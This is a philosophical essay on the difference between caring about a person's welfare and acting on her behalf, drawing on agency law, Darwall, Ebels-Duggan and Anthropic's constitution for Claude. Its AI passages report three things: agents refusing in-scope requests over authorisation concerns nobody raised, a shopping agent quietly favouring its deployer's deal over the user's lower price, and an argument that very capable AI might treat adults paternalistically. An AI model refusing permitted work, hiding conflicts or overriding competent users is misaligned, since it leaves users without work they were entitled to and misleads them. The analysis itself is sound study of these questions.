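# Caring About Another Agent and Acting on Their Behalf: How the Two Are Defined, Measured and Told Apart

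## The two relations, and an example with numbers

One agent can serve another by caring about them or by acting on their behalf. "Agent" here means anything that makes choices, whether a person, an institution or an AI system. Caring about someone means giving weight to her welfare, or how well her life goes, for its own sake when choosing what to do. Acting on someone's behalf means reliably pursuing what she already wanted. The two often lead to the same actions, and ordinary speech doesn't distinguish them. When they lead to different actions, anyone judging a helper needs to know which one the helper is doing.

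In this example, Anna is 78 and comes home from hospital next week after a fall. She has asked only for her piano to be back in the front room when she returns. It has been in a neighbour's garage since she redecorated. Her friend Tom has a free weekend. He cares about Anna and worries that she will fall again, so he would spend the weekend fitting rails in her bathroom and taking up the loose rugs, which he expects to do her more good than the piano would. Maria has the same weekend free, but she sees her task as getting done what Anna wants done, so she moves the piano. She may mention the rugs, and she may privately think that Tom has the better idea, but she does not replace Anna's request with her own view of what is good for Anna.

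The standard American legal form for a role like Maria's is the power of attorney, a document in which one person (the principal) authorises another to handle her affairs. The West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* requires the authorised person to follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as he actually knows them, and otherwise to act in her best interest. The statute also requires him to act loyally for her benefit. The document can waive that duty, but it cannot remove the duty to follow her known expectations.

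Medical ethics has a similar pair of roles for a surrogate, who decides for a patient who can no longer do so. *The Medical Surrogate as Fiduciary Agent* (2017) describes two prevailing views of this surrogate, either as the patient's agent, who carries out a will the patient formed beforehand, or as a custodian, who judges for herself how best to protect the patient's interests. The *Annotated Dissertation Chapter Outline*, the plan of a philosophical thesis on trusteeship, more generally distinguishes a benefactor, who acts for the beneficiary's good, from a trustee, who acts on the beneficiary's behalf and must therefore be open to the possibility that the beneficiary holds values that conflict with her own well-being.

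### The terms

The *helper* is the agent whose conduct we are examining, and the *recipient* is the agent the helper cares about or acts for. Tom and Maria are helpers, and Anna is the recipient.

*Welfare* is how well the recipient's life goes. Philosophers dispute what it consists in, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* lists everyday phrases for it: "faring well", being well off, and flourishing. Something can be part of a person's welfare without her recognising it as such. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a child learns tennis and simply finds it fun, without thinking that it is good for him, and the instructor can still be acting for the child's good.

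*Desires* are what the recipient herself wants; economists and AI researchers usually call them "preferences". The philosopher Darwall (2002) argues in *Welfare and Rational Care* that a person's good differs from what she values or prefers, even when she prefers it rationally. He grants that helping someone realise her values is almost always a significant part of advancing her welfare. So Tom, like Anna, thinks the piano would do her some good, but he thinks the rails would do her more.

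A *utility function* gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The word "utility" can also mean a person's own happiness. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications*, an essay that builds a simple mathematical model of caring, separates the two meanings. An agent's "personal utility" is its own welfare, and its "terminal utility" is what it strives to maximise. If an agent cares about others, its terminal utility includes their welfare as well as its own.

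The model adds these up in the simplest way available. An agent's terminal utility is the sum of everyone's welfare, with each person's welfare multiplied by a number that expresses how much the agent cares about that person. That number is the *caring weight*. With one helper and one recipient the formula is

U = g + w × b

where g is the helper's own gain, b is the recipient's welfare as the helper judges it, and w is the caring weight. The helper's weight on itself is fixed at 1, since only the ratio between weights has any meaning. A helper with w = 0 is completely selfish towards the recipient, and one with w = 1 counts her welfare exactly as it counts its own. At w = ½ it is indifferent between one unit of welfare for itself and two units for her. The primer's own illustration is a mother who gives a weight of ½ to her partner and to each of her children, and 1/10,000 to every stranger,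 which is just enough for her to sacrifice herself to save ten thousand of them.

The weight measures how much someone cares about each unit of another's welfare, but it is easy to misread as a measure of how much they would sacrifice. A grandfather may give his grandchild's welfare a weight below 1 and still die to save the child, presumably because the child has so much more life to lose.

### Three options

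Tom and Maria have the same three options for the weekend. Each helper can *keep* the time for themselves, *improve* Anna's house in the way they think best for her, or do *as asked* and bring back the piano. The table gives each option three invented scores. The middle column shows how good the helper thinks the option is for Anna, and the last shows how far it satisfies Anna's desires.

| Option | Helper's own gain | Recipient's welfare, as the helper judges it | Satisfaction of the recipient's desires |
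|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Improve | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| As asked | 6 | 5 | 9 |

With either job, the helper loses 4 of the 10 units that a free weekend is worth. A caring helper adds the first column to w times the second and chooses the option with the highest total. A helper who aims only at Anna's desires chooses the option with the highest number in the third column.

| Helper | Keep | Improve | As asked | Choice |
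|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring weight 0.1 | 10 | 6.8 | 6.5 | Keep |
| Caring weight 1 | 10 | 14 | 11 | Improve |
| Caring weight 100 | 10 | 806 | 506 | Improve |
| Aims only at desires | 0 | 2 | 9 | As asked |

The helper with a weight of 0.1 does care about Anna. It would give up a little for her, but not 4 units for a benefit it counts as 0.8. The choice switches from "keep" to "improve" at w = 0.5, the helper's loss divided by Anna's gain (4/8).

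No weight leads the helper to choose "as asked". The total for "improve" exceeds the total for "as asked" by (6 + 8w) − (6 + 5w) = 3w, which is positive whenever the helper cares at all. At w = 0 the two jobs tie at 6, and "keep" beats both. Raising the weight from 1 to 100 widens the gap, because the weight applies to the second column and the request appears in the third. If Anna's complaint is that Tom never does what she asks, Tom caring more in the way he already does will not help her.

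Larger stakes do not change this either, though they do change how much a helper must care before acting. The primer gives the example of a donor who is a hundred times richer than the person who would receive $100. If welfare grows with the logarithm of wealth, the poor person gains about a hundred times what the donor loses, so the donor will give at any weight above 1/100. Suppose instead that a law takes $100 from each of ten million rich citizens and sends it to ten million poor people abroad. Each citizen still loses only her own $100, but the total benefit is ten million times as large, so she will favour the law at any weight above roughly one in a billion. A very small weight can therefore produce generous conduct when the helper loses little compared with the good done. In Anna's case, multiplying both welfare scores by a thousand would turn the helper with weight 0.1 into an improver,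 and the piano would stay in the garage.

The result depends on the scores. Suppose moving the piano were easier and left the helper with 8 units instead of 6. A caring helper would then do as Anna asked at any weight between 0.4 and about 0.67, because moving the piano would do her some good for little effort. Above 0.67 it would go back to the rails, so more care would lead it away from what she asked for. It would comply at the lower weights only because of how much effort each job happened to take.

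The result also depends on the helper's idea of welfare. If Tom believed that Anna's life goes well exactly to the extent that she gets what she wants, he would copy the third column into the second and move the piano at any weight above 4/9. The *Annotated Dissertation Chapter Outline* concedes that sophisticated desire-based theories of welfare blur the line between benefactor and trustee in this way. It replies that such theories no longer describe what is good for a person, but what is good according to her. The claim that care never turns into acting on behalf therefore applies when the helper's judgment of the recipient's welfare can differ from the recipient's wishes.

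A more basic difficulty is that adding the first column to the second makes sense only if one unit means the same for Tom as for Anna. The primer doesn't fully define "personal utility", but it suggests several ways to find a common unit. One is to ask what trade-off two people would accept if neither knew which of the two they would turn out to be. A helper that aims only at satisfying Anna's desires avoids this problem, because it needs to know only which option she wants most.

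### Four questions in one contrast

Tom and Maria differ in more than one way. The contrast between caring about someone and acting on their behalf combines four questions: how much the helper cares, whether it aims at the recipient's welfare or her desires, which of her desires count, and whether it has any standing to act for her. Answering one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others.

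The amount and the aim vary separately. A helper can put a weight on Anna's desires instead of her welfare by multiplying the third column rather than the second. At a weight of 0.1 on desires, the totals are 10, 6.2 and 6.9, and the helper stays at home. At a weight of 1, they are 10, 8 and 15, and it does as asked. A helper that cares a little about what Anna wants therefore acts the same here as one that cares a little about how she fares. The difference in aim shows in their behavior only at higher weights. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have argued over whether a very small weight of either sort would be enough.

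A helper that aims only at Anna's desires must still choose which ones. The 9 in the table reflects her *prior desires*, the ones she had before any helper could influence them. After a month with the rails she may be glad of them, but that would be an *induced desire*, one she has because of what the helper did. The outline rejects justifying an act by approval that depends on the act having taken place. Its example is that a sufficiently manipulative upbringing could guarantee a child's later consent. Anna's *idealized desires* are what she would want after better information and more reflection. If an hour with a physiotherapist would lead her to score the rails at 9 and the piano at 4, a helper that aims at her idealized desires fits the rails, as Tom does, but for a different reason. *The Medical Surrogate as Fiduciary Agent* similarly distinguishes a patient's instructions from her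 will, arguing that a surrogate must sometimes depart from her written directive because doing so represents her will better, and not necessarily because it is in her best interest.

The table does not include standing. If Anna gives Tom power of attorney, no score changes, but Tom may now be able to sign a contract with a builder that binds her. Maria needs no such authority to carry the piano in, as long as someone lets her into the house. The philosophers Edlich and Vandieken, in *Acting on Behalf of Another*, reserve the phrase "on behalf of" for conduct that rests on claims, duties or powers that belong first to the other person. It is useful to call this *representing*, because a helper can pursue what someone wants without holding any of her powers. Edlich and Vandieken treat standing as independent of both the helper's motive and whether the recipient benefits, and they accept that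 a representative can therefore act against the interests of the person represented.

One helper can also have different relations to different people at the same time. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude, distinguishes the people on whose behalf Claude should act from others whose interests it should merely give weight to. It gives the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should still care about the wellbeing of the person on the other side and be honest and considerate towards them, but should not represent their interests.

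## Does the helper act out of concern, or in the recipient's name?

When one person does something for another, "for" can refer to the helper's motive, the effect on the recipient, or the helper's standing, meaning what entitles the helper to act. Edlich and Vandieken use two cases to separate motive from effect. In the first, Sally drops her pencil and John hands it back because he cares about her interests, so he acts for her sake. In the second, Chris hands it back because he is about to ask Sally for a favour and wants her in a good mood. He also acts in her interest, but for his own sake.

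Neither man acts on Sally's behalf in Edlich and Vandieken's sense, because anyone in the room could pick up a pencil without drawing on any right, duty or power of Sally's. Edlich and Vandieken grant that dictionaries also define "on behalf of" as "for the benefit of", and that people speak of collecting money on behalf of the poor. They set this usage aside because it misses what a lawyer, a proxy voter and a bystander who speaks up for a victim have in common, which is that they all act on something that belongs to another person.

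### Standing that comes from the recipient

Edlich and Vandieken call this common feature *normative other-directedness*. An action has it if and only if the helper acts on claims, duties or powers that derive from the recipient's own, and doing so is part of what makes it that action. A *claim* is something that others owe the recipient. A *normative power* is an ability to change what people owe one another, for example by signing a contract, giving consent or casting a vote. The second condition rules out accidental connections. Casting a proxy vote always involves using the absent member's right to vote, but picking up a pencil is the same act whoever owns it.

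A helper can have derived standing in two ways. One is *representation*, in which the helper takes the recipient's place. Edlich and Vandieken call this *normative replacement*. Within some domain, some of the recipient's claims, duties and powers pass to the helper, and while the arrangement lasts, only the helper can act on them. The recipient remains their primary bearer, however, so the helper's standing still depends on hers. A member who gives her vote to a proxy can no longer cast it herself. If a client puts a lawyer in charge of her property, the lawyer can sell it and can place her under new obligations by signing for her, but she cannot sell it herself until she withdraws the authority.

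The requirement that the recipient lose the power seems too strict. Someone who grants a power of attorney normally keeps the ability to sign for herself, so if Anna authorised Tom to hire a builder, either of them could hire one. Tom would still be Anna's representative, because his signature would bind her. Edlich and Vandieken allow in a footnote that a client may keep some powers over the matter and that replacement comes in degrees.

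In *normative support*, the helper backs up the recipient's claims without taking her place. For example, a student, Dominique, leaves her laptop in a seminar room, and Peter tries to steal it. Her classmates tell him to leave it alone, and when she returns they demand that he apologise to her. Their demand rests on her right to the laptop, but they remain third parties. They could not accept the apology for her, and their demand still stands when she makes her own.

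The same person can try to represent one person and then support another. Laura, in a foul mood, insults and pushes her neighbour Alfred on the stairs. Her partner Trish offers Alfred an apology on Laura's behalf, then tells Laura that she should apologise. Trish is trying to represent Laura when she speaks to Alfred, and her words count as Laura's apology only if the couple have some understanding that each may speak for the other. If Laura had already refused to apologise, Trish would only be pretending to apologise for her. Trish needs nobody's permission to support Alfred by telling Laura to apologise. Edlich and Vandieken think that members of the moral community generally have standing to press one another's valid claims, although a person can lose that standing through hypocrisy or complicity.

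Support does not require the recipient's approval. Kyle hears a man insult Sarah with a racist remark on the metro. Sarah pretends not to notice, and Kyle assumes that she would rather let it pass, but he confronts the man anyway. Edlich and Vandieken hold that he does so on Sarah's behalf, because he presses her claim not to be insulted. A critic could object that Kyle is defending a general rule against racist insults, whoever the victim is. They reply that someone who only points out the broken rule does not demand that the man make amends to Sarah, as Kyle does. They acknowledge that this reply depends on a relational view of morality, in which people owe their obligations to particular others. A reader who rejects that view has less reason to treat support as a separate category. Representation does not depend on it, since contracts and voting rules create derived standing under any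 view of morality.

### Representing someone without caring about them

A lawyer who dislikes her client and works only for the fee can still bind the client with her signature, because her power to do so comes from the client's authorisation and does not depend on her feelings. For the same reason, a representative can act against the recipient's interests and still act in the recipient's name. Edlich and Vandieken distinguish whether an act succeeds as representation from whether the representative ought to have performed it. If a lawyer signs a contract that is within her authority but that she should not have signed, she deserves blame, but the contract still binds the client. If the client had authorised her to sign only one specific agreement and she signed another, she would deserve blame and the client would not be bound.

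Alignment researchers mostly want a helper to reliably pursue what the user wants, as Maria did for Anna in the previous example. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai describe value alignment as the notion that an AI system must act in accordance with its users' values. A system could do that for someone who had never authorised it to do anything.

Maria's errand involves both senses. To get the piano out of the garage, she has to tell the neighbour that Anna wants it back, and so she relies on Anna's ownership and request. She uses none of Anna's claims or powers when she carries the piano home and puts it in the front room, so by Edlich and Vandieken's definition she does that part for Anna but not on her behalf. They make a similar point about lawyers, who represent a client in negotiations but also look up information that will help her case. Much of what people want from helpers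 is work of this sort, and Anna cannot use a test of standing to find out whether Maria does it well.

The philosopher Neil Roughley's account fits Maria better. As SciPod's *Being on Someone's Side* summarises it, a person acts on another's behalf when she takes on a goal because she believes it is the other's goal, and treats that fact as her justification. If Anna wants medicine from the chemist's and it is about to close, Maria has a reason to hurry. She needs no formal authority, and her own opinion of what would be good for Anna does not guide her. Roughley requires the helper to act for the right reason as well as reliably. A machine that fetched whatever Anna wanted, without representing the goal as Anna's, would act on her behalf in the alignment sense but not in Roughley's.

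The table compares five helpers on motive, effect, standing and the pursuit of the recipient's desires.

| Helper | Concern for the recipient? | Benefit to the recipient? | Standing derived from the recipient? | Pursues what the recipient wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John returns Sally's pencil | Yes | Yes | No | Presumably |
| Chris returns it to win a favour | No | Yes | No | Presumably |
| Kyle confronts the man on the metro | Possibly | Unclear | Yes | No, as far as he can tell |
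| An authorised lawyer signs a harmful contract that her client would have refused | Possibly | No | Yes | No |
| Maria carries the piano home | Possibly | Yes | No | Yes |

Most people choosing a helper would prefer Maria to the lawyer in the table. But a third party, such as a builder about to start work on Anna's bathroom, wants to know whether Tom's signature obliges Anna to pay. The builder can't determine this from Tom's kindness or his record of doing what Anna asks.

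### The duties that come with the role

Because a representative can misuse their powers, the law attaches duties to the role. A *fiduciary* is someone who holds power over another's affairs and must use it for that person. Riedl and Desai quote the definition of agency from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American law. Under that definition, agency is the fiduciary relationship that arises when a principal shows that she agrees to have an agent act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents to do so.

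Instructions never cover everything, so an agent also has *implied authority* to do what he reasonably understands the task to need. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, a principal wants a document to arrive by 10 a.m. and will pay up to $100. A courier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. The agent can reasonably choose the courier because of recent problems with the mail. If he spends $150, he has probably exceeded his authority and would have to pay the extra $50 himself.

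The *duty of loyalty* requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit in all matters within the relationship. An agent who is asked to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and finds them for $9,000 may not bill the principal for the full sum and keep the difference. The *duty of care* concerns competence and diligence. Neither duty requires the agent to feel anything. A lawyer who finds her client tiresome can fulfil both, while Tom, despite his concern, could breach the duty of care if he held power of attorney and hired the first builder who came to the door.

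Riedl and Desai argue that AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as produce text, create a loyalty problem distinct from alignment. For example, a user wants an item for less than $500. Her shopping agent finds it for $425 and for $450, but buys it for $450 because the company that deploys the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase meets her stated limit, and she may never learn of the lower price. A human agent who did this would violate the duty of loyalty.

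Riedl and Desai distinguish this from plain error, such as a shopping bot paying $31.43 for a dozen eggs or an airline's chatbot authorising a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. The duty of loyalty is less clearly separate from alignment than they suggest. The user surely wanted the lower price as well, so an agent that reliably pursued everything she wanted would have taken the $425 offer. The duty of loyalty adds a reason to find out who profited when the agent fell short.

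The law disciplines human agents by making them pay or punishing them. It can do neither to software, so several writers want to place the duties on companies. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief, argues that developers and deployers of agents should count as fiduciaries, especially where the stakes are high. They would have to act in users' best interests within the delegated task, free from undisclosed conflicts of interest. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, argues that a deployer can owe duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality because of how a system is marketed and designed, how it presents itself, and how users in fact rely on it. On this view, a company could owe fiduciary duties even for a helper that does not represent anyone, such as a chatbot that had won a user's trust but never had the power to act for her.

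These proposals don't settle what a loyal agent should aim for. In *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, Greenwood gives the example of Bob, who asks his AI agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. Greenwood says a loyal agent would prioritise Bob's stated interests. Stanford HAI's standard is users' best interests. Tom and Maria could each claim to be loyal to Anna under one of these descriptions.

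### Principals and others in Claude's constitution

Askell and colleagues also use the word "principals" in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, to mean the parties on whose behalf Claude should act and whose instructions it should therefore give weight to. The three types of principal are Anthropic, the *operators* who build products on the model, and the *users* who talk to it.

A party's role in the conversation determines whether it is an operator or a user. A developer who builds an app and uses it can be both. When one instance of Claude directs others, it acts as their operator or user. If Claude translates for someone, that person is a principal and the other speaker is not. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat those instructions as information about the email, not as commands.

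Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about both its principals and other people. They say its helpfulness should come from care for users' overall flourishing, without being paternalistic. Only principals, however, have a say in what Claude does. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way. Claude's relation to a principal resembles Maria's relation to Anna more than representation in Edlich and Vandieken's sense. A model that fixes a user's code holds none of her powers, although one that negotiates for her might.

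Having three principals also divides Claude's loyalty. Askell and colleagues generally give Anthropic the most trust, then operators, then users, though they say this is not a strict hierarchy and that users have some entitlements operators cannot override. In one example, an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather with customers. Claude should assume there is a plausible business reason, such as not wanting to seem to predict delays, and should tell a customer who asks that it cannot discuss the subject, so the customer at least learns that a restriction exists. But Claude should also assume that users may be unable to see an operator's instructions. If those instructions favoured one seller over another, publishing the general rules would not by itself meet Stanford HAI's condition that users face no undisclosed conflicts.

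Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not behave as Anthropic intends, so experiments are needed to establish whether models treat people differently according to their assigned roles. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* says the company does not intend the text as a rigid legal document, so calling someone a principal does not settle whether Claude can legally bind that person.

### Who authorised the helper, for what, and until when

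Anyone judging a helper that speaks or signs for someone else should find out where its authority came from. Often the recipient granted it, but not always. Parents can speak for young children without their permission because an established practice gives parents that role. Such practices can be unjust. Edlich and Vandieken mention societies in which husbands could sign contracts for their wives without their consent, and leave open whether those husbands really represented their wives or were only thought to. General acceptance of a helper's authority is therefore weak evidence that the recipient has any reason to accept it.

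An AI agent may get its task from the user and other instructions from the deployer that the user never saw, so the judge has to ask about both. People may also claim authority they don't have. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, since people may imitate the company to manipulate the model.

Authority also has a domain. Anna's request entitles Maria to collect the piano from the neighbour, but not to sell it and spend the money on bathroom rails. A helper can also serve someone badly by refusing work within that domain. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* reports this failure from a legal test of AI agents in 47 scenarios. The language model that graded the responses flagged cases in which the tested model declined requests within its scope, citing concerns about authorisation that the scenario did not call for. The report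 warns against treating its pass rates as broad evidence about AI agents, but people can fail in the same way, as when an assistant refuses to collect a parcel without a signed letter.

It also matters whether and how the recipient can take the authority back. Laura can stop Trish from apologising on her behalf by telling her not to. A client's disapproval does not end her lawyer's power, which may last until she revokes it. A young child cannot dismiss his parents at all. Askell and colleagues write that Claude should comply if Anthropic genuinely asks it to pause or to stop an action, and should express any disagreement openly instead of undermining the request. That power is Anthropic's, so a judge would still need to ask what the user can stop.

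Kolt (2026) warns in the *Notre Dame Law Review* that monitoring and enforcement might not work for AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. Anna could ring Tom and tell him not to sign with the builder, but an AI agent given the same job might have signed the contract and paid the deposit before she picked up the phone.

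## Is the aim the recipient's welfare or the recipient's desires?

Suppose Anna has given Tom power of attorney over her money. He can now hire a builder to fit the bathroom rails or movers to bring back the piano, but he still has to choose between what he thinks is good for her and what she asked for. Stephen Darwall argues that to care about someone is to be guided by her welfare, which can differ from what she wants. Kyla Ebels-Duggan, in *Against Beneficence* (2008), argues instead that love means sharing another person's ends (the things she has set out to do) and deferring to her choices, and by that standard Maria is the more loving friend.

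### What a caring person would want for her

A person can want someone's life to go well without caring about her. John Stuart Mill thought that people first want money for what it buys and then, by association, come to want it for itself. Darwall points out that a wish for another person's good could arise in the same way, or on a whim, without any concern for that person. If she suffered, someone with only such a wish would be frustrated, as people are when any wish goes unmet, while someone who cared about her would be sad for her. The caring weight w doesn't measure this difference, because a helper with an odd fixation on Anna's welfare could have the same w as Tom.

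Darwall defines welfare in terms of this kind of concern. In his *rational care theory of welfare*, calling something good for a person means that it is rational to want it for her insofar as one cares about her. People who accept this definition can still disagree about which things are good for her.

Darwall's main case is a man with depression who would rather stay in bed than go out with friends. The man knows that he would enjoy the evening and that going out would be better for him, but he doesn't see why that matters, because he doesn't believe he is worth caring about. Darwall thinks the man is mistaken about his own worth but is not contradicting himself, as he would be if "good for me" simply meant "what I have reason to want". So Darwall explains "good for him" from the standpoint of someone who cares about him, whether or not the man can take up that standpoint himself. A friend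 who imagines how worthless the man feels has *empathy*, while a friend who sees him as someone who matters, and so wants him to have the evening out for his own sake, has *sympathy*.

Darwall's second argument is based on self-sacrifice. People give up some of their own welfare for things they care about more, as parents often do when they work for things that will benefit their children decades after the parents have died. If a person's good were the same as whatever she valued, she could never lose on balance by pursuing what she valued most, and only weakness of will could lead her to sacrifice her own good. Darwall concludes that welfare and values must differ.

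Caring about the depressed man's welfare does not by itself entitle his friend to drag him out of bed. Darwall distinguishes care from *respect*, which responds to a person's dignity as a free agent and so to what she herself considers good. A toddler's refusal to eat broccoli matters to his parent only as a sign of how unpleasant eating it would be for him. Once he is a competent adult, his will matters in its own right, and a parent who still considered only his good would be paternalistic. Darwall notes that people use "on her behalf" for things they do out of respect as well as care.

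But Maria does more than this kind of respect requires. In Darwall's account, Anna's values give her reasons to pursue them and give other people reasons to let her. Tom could respect her in this sense by leaving the piano in the garage and not stopping her from hiring movers. Maria adopts Anna's goal and spends her weekend on it, so her conduct falls outside Darwall's pair of attitudes, or at least involves more than respect.

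Critics might object that Darwall has the order backwards, since concern for a person seems to be a response to her good, which must therefore exist first. He replies with the case of a novelist who believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two of the novelist's friends agree on every fact about him but disagree about whether the pleasant illusion is good for him. Darwall thinks they can only be disagreeing about whether to want it for his sake. That is plausible, but the theory does not show which friend is right. Tom may care deeply about Anna but reason badly about her good, so anyone judging him needs a further account of what is good for people.

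Darwall offers one, although his definition does not depend on it. He thinks the best life consists largely of activities in which a person appreciates things of real worth. His examples include listening to a moving performance of Samuel Barber's "Knoxville: Summer of 1915" and raising children. If he is right, Tom has probably scored the piano too low, even as a judgment about Anna's welfare.

Darwall's account is weakest where it separates care from respect. He defines welfare in terms of care, so he cannot also define care as concern for welfare without circularity. He answers that care is a real psychological state, which people can recognise and refer to without a definition. He cites psychological research on sympathy, and observes that we explain someone's wish for another's good by saying that she cares, never the other way round. But the care people feel for an adult usually includes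 wanting others to listen to her. If it is rational to want that for Anna's sake, then heeding her wishes is part of her welfare, and caring about her includes much of what respecting her involves. Darwall can say that this part of a friend's attitude is really respect, but he would then need a way to distinguish it from care without already assuming what welfare is.

### Sharing her ends

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) summarises Ebels-Duggan's objection that theories treating love as concern for the other person's welfare make the loved person too passive. On these theories, the lover tries to find out what the loved person's well-being consists in and then promotes it, if necessary by thwarting that person's own efforts. Ebels-Duggan finds this disrespectful and demeaning. In her view, love holds between two agents who each recognise and engage with the other's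 capacity to run her own life.

Suppose Leila wants to leave a secure job and train as a potter. Her husband Omar expects her to be poorer and more anxious, and he is probably right. If he aims only at her welfare, he has a reason to exaggerate the risks and deliberately not post her application. If he adopts her goal, he tells her what worries him, and when she decides to go ahead he clears the garage for a kiln. He can defer to her and still give his opinion, as long as he stops treating it as a reason to work against her.

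According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the welfare view reply that promoting someone's well-being normally includes promoting her autonomy. Tom could include this in his scores. He rated the rails at 8 for Anna's welfare and the piano at 5. If he adds 4 for letting her decide about her own house, the piano rises to 9 and he moves it. But if her doctor then reports that her balance is worse, and Tom raises the rails to 10, he overrules her again. Counting autonomy as part of welfare makes interference rarer, but Anna still gets her way only when Tom's total favours her choice.

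A bolder reply is that a person can define her own well-being only by exercising her autonomy, so a lover who overrides her fails to promote it. This would protect Leila from Omar completely, but it would also mean that he could not think she was mistaken about her own welfare, and surely a loving husband can think that. The reply also fits the case of the depressed man poorly, since his illness seems to be distorting the choices that are supposed to define his good.

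Death is another problem for the welfare view. The philosopher Neera Badhwar asks how people can go on loving someone who is beyond harm or benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the desire to benefit the person turns into a wish that one could. That describes grief well enough, but a widow who spends a year finishing her husband's book is doing more than wishing. She can still share his ends even though she can no longer affect his welfare.

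The philosopher David Velleman doubts that love must have an aim of either sort. He gives the example of a troublemaking relative whom you love without wanting to be near him or to promote his well-being. The encyclopedia replies that you may have the concern but also a stronger wish to avoid him. In terms of the caring weight, w would be above zero, but the burden on you of an afternoon with him would be greater than w times the good it did him. He would get no help from you whether the concern was absent or outweighed.

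Ebels-Duggan's account has most difficulty with people whose ends are bad for them. The depressed man wants to stay in bed, and a friend who shared that end would close the curtains for him. She could appeal to his other ends, such as the friendships he valued before he fell ill, but then she would be choosing which of his ends to share, and her view of what is good for him would probably guide the choice. The account also has difficulty with infants, who have few ends to share.

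In contrast to Ebels-Duggan, Tsai argues in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* that a closer relationship can strengthen the case for paternalistic interference. Philosophers usually consider how much harm the person faces and how far something has impaired her capacity to choose. Tsai adds the relationship between the two people. Friends and partners have a shared history, know each other well, pursue projects together and have made themselves vulnerable to each other. A stranger who hid someone's cigarettes would wrong her, but a close friend might not. Tsai accepts that friends and partners can also interfere too much.

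He thinks people object to paternalism mainly because it limits what they can do and because it shows distrust of their ability to judge what is good for them or to bring it about. His examples differ in which ability is distrusted, and this difference matters more than he suggests. In one, a man packs a cardigan for a job interview, and his spouse swaps it for a blazer as he leaves for the airport. He wants the job, so the spouse overrides his choice of means to his own end. In another, a woman does not tell her roommate that the roommate's abusive ex-boyfriend came to the door, because she fears the two will get back together. The roommate may want to get back together with him, so the woman's interference sets aside one of the roommate's ends.

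On the view that helpers should share a person's ends, the blazer could therefore be acceptable and the silence about the ex-boyfriend wrong. If the view also requires helpers to defer to her choices, the blazer is wrong too. Knowing someone well does not decide between these versions, because it makes a spouse better both at predicting what their partner wants and at judging what would do their partner good.

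Some accounts of what people owe to those they do not love also appeal to sharing ends. Herman's *Challenges of Beneficence* bases duties to help on engaging with a person's ends instead of meeting her needs, partly because the world has so much need that a duty to meet it could take over the helper's own life and relationships.

Rivera (2011), in *Harmful Beneficence*, argues that giving a recipient what she has chosen can harm her free agency, especially when she depends heavily on the helper. The helper may choose means that use up resources she needs for later choices, or may weaken her ability to deliberate for herself. If Maria handled every errand, bill and phone call exactly as Anna wished for a year, Anna might then be unable to dismiss her.

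### Welfare, agency and obedience

Rivera's point suggests that a helper can also care about Anna's *agency*, meaning her ability to achieve her goals as she defines them, which is broader than satisfying her latest request. A helper can also simply obey. If Anna calls Maria and misspeaks, asking her to put the piano in the back room, Maria will put it there if she is simply obeying, but will check what Anna meant if she cares about Anna's agency.

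These aims go with different parts of ordinary morality. Concern for welfare, as the helper understands it, leads to relieving suffering and making people happy. Concern for agency goes with honesty, fairness and keeping agreements, because people need these from one another to pursue different goals side by side. Obedience goes with loyalty, humility and respect for authority.

Alignment researchers have argued that the choice between these aims depends on how capable the two parties are. On this argument, concern for welfare makes most sense towards those who are much less capable than the helper or who cannot decide for themselves, such as animals, infants and people not yet born. A helper cannot negotiate with an infant, and it may be able to choose what future people will want. Concern for agency suits parties of similar ability. If two neighbours each pursued the other's welfare rather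 than the other's agency, they could easily end up fighting, because they would disagree about what welfare is, have other goals as well, and be unsure of each other's motives. Obedience suits a trustworthy party who is more capable than the helper, as when soldiers follow a plan that none of them could have drawn up. But the less capable party often can't tell whether the more capable one deserves trust, which cult leaders exploit.

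The argument has an awkward implication for very capable AI systems. An AI system that reliably does what people intend resembles the obedient helper. But if obedience suits the weaker party, it is an unnatural attitude for a machine far more capable than the people it serves. If the argument is taken as advice, such a machine should move towards treating adults as adults treat infants.

Darwall's case of the growing child suggests a better test, which is whether the recipient is competent to run their own life. Parents have to start giving their child's will independent weight when he becomes a competent agent, even if they are still far wiser than he is. Similarly, an accountant who understands money much better than her client still has to let the client decide what to spend it on. If competence is what matters, then what a helper owes a competent adult does not depend on how much more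 intelligent the helper is. The difference in ability does affect how much advice the helper should offer and how easily it could manipulate the recipient.

There are objections to the capability argument in the cases of animals and future people, even where the gap is real. Many people who care about future generations would be horrified by a future in which humans had lost control of their lives and machines kept them constantly happy. They seem to care about future people's freedom as well as their happiness. Animals have preferences too, and a helper could try to satisfy those instead of adding up an animal's pleasures and pains.

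For animals, a defender of the welfare view can answer that their choices often go badly wrong in places they do not understand, as when a deer runs into the road or a dog eats chocolate. Someone much cleverer can also get an animal to prefer almost anything by slightly changing what it sees or smells, so it may be unclear what the animal's preference is. A critic can reply that the deer wants not to be hit by a car, and that fencing the road serves this desire using knowledge the deer lacks. This reply works for the fence but less well for a dog on a strict diet, unless the helper assumes that the dog cares about its long-term health.

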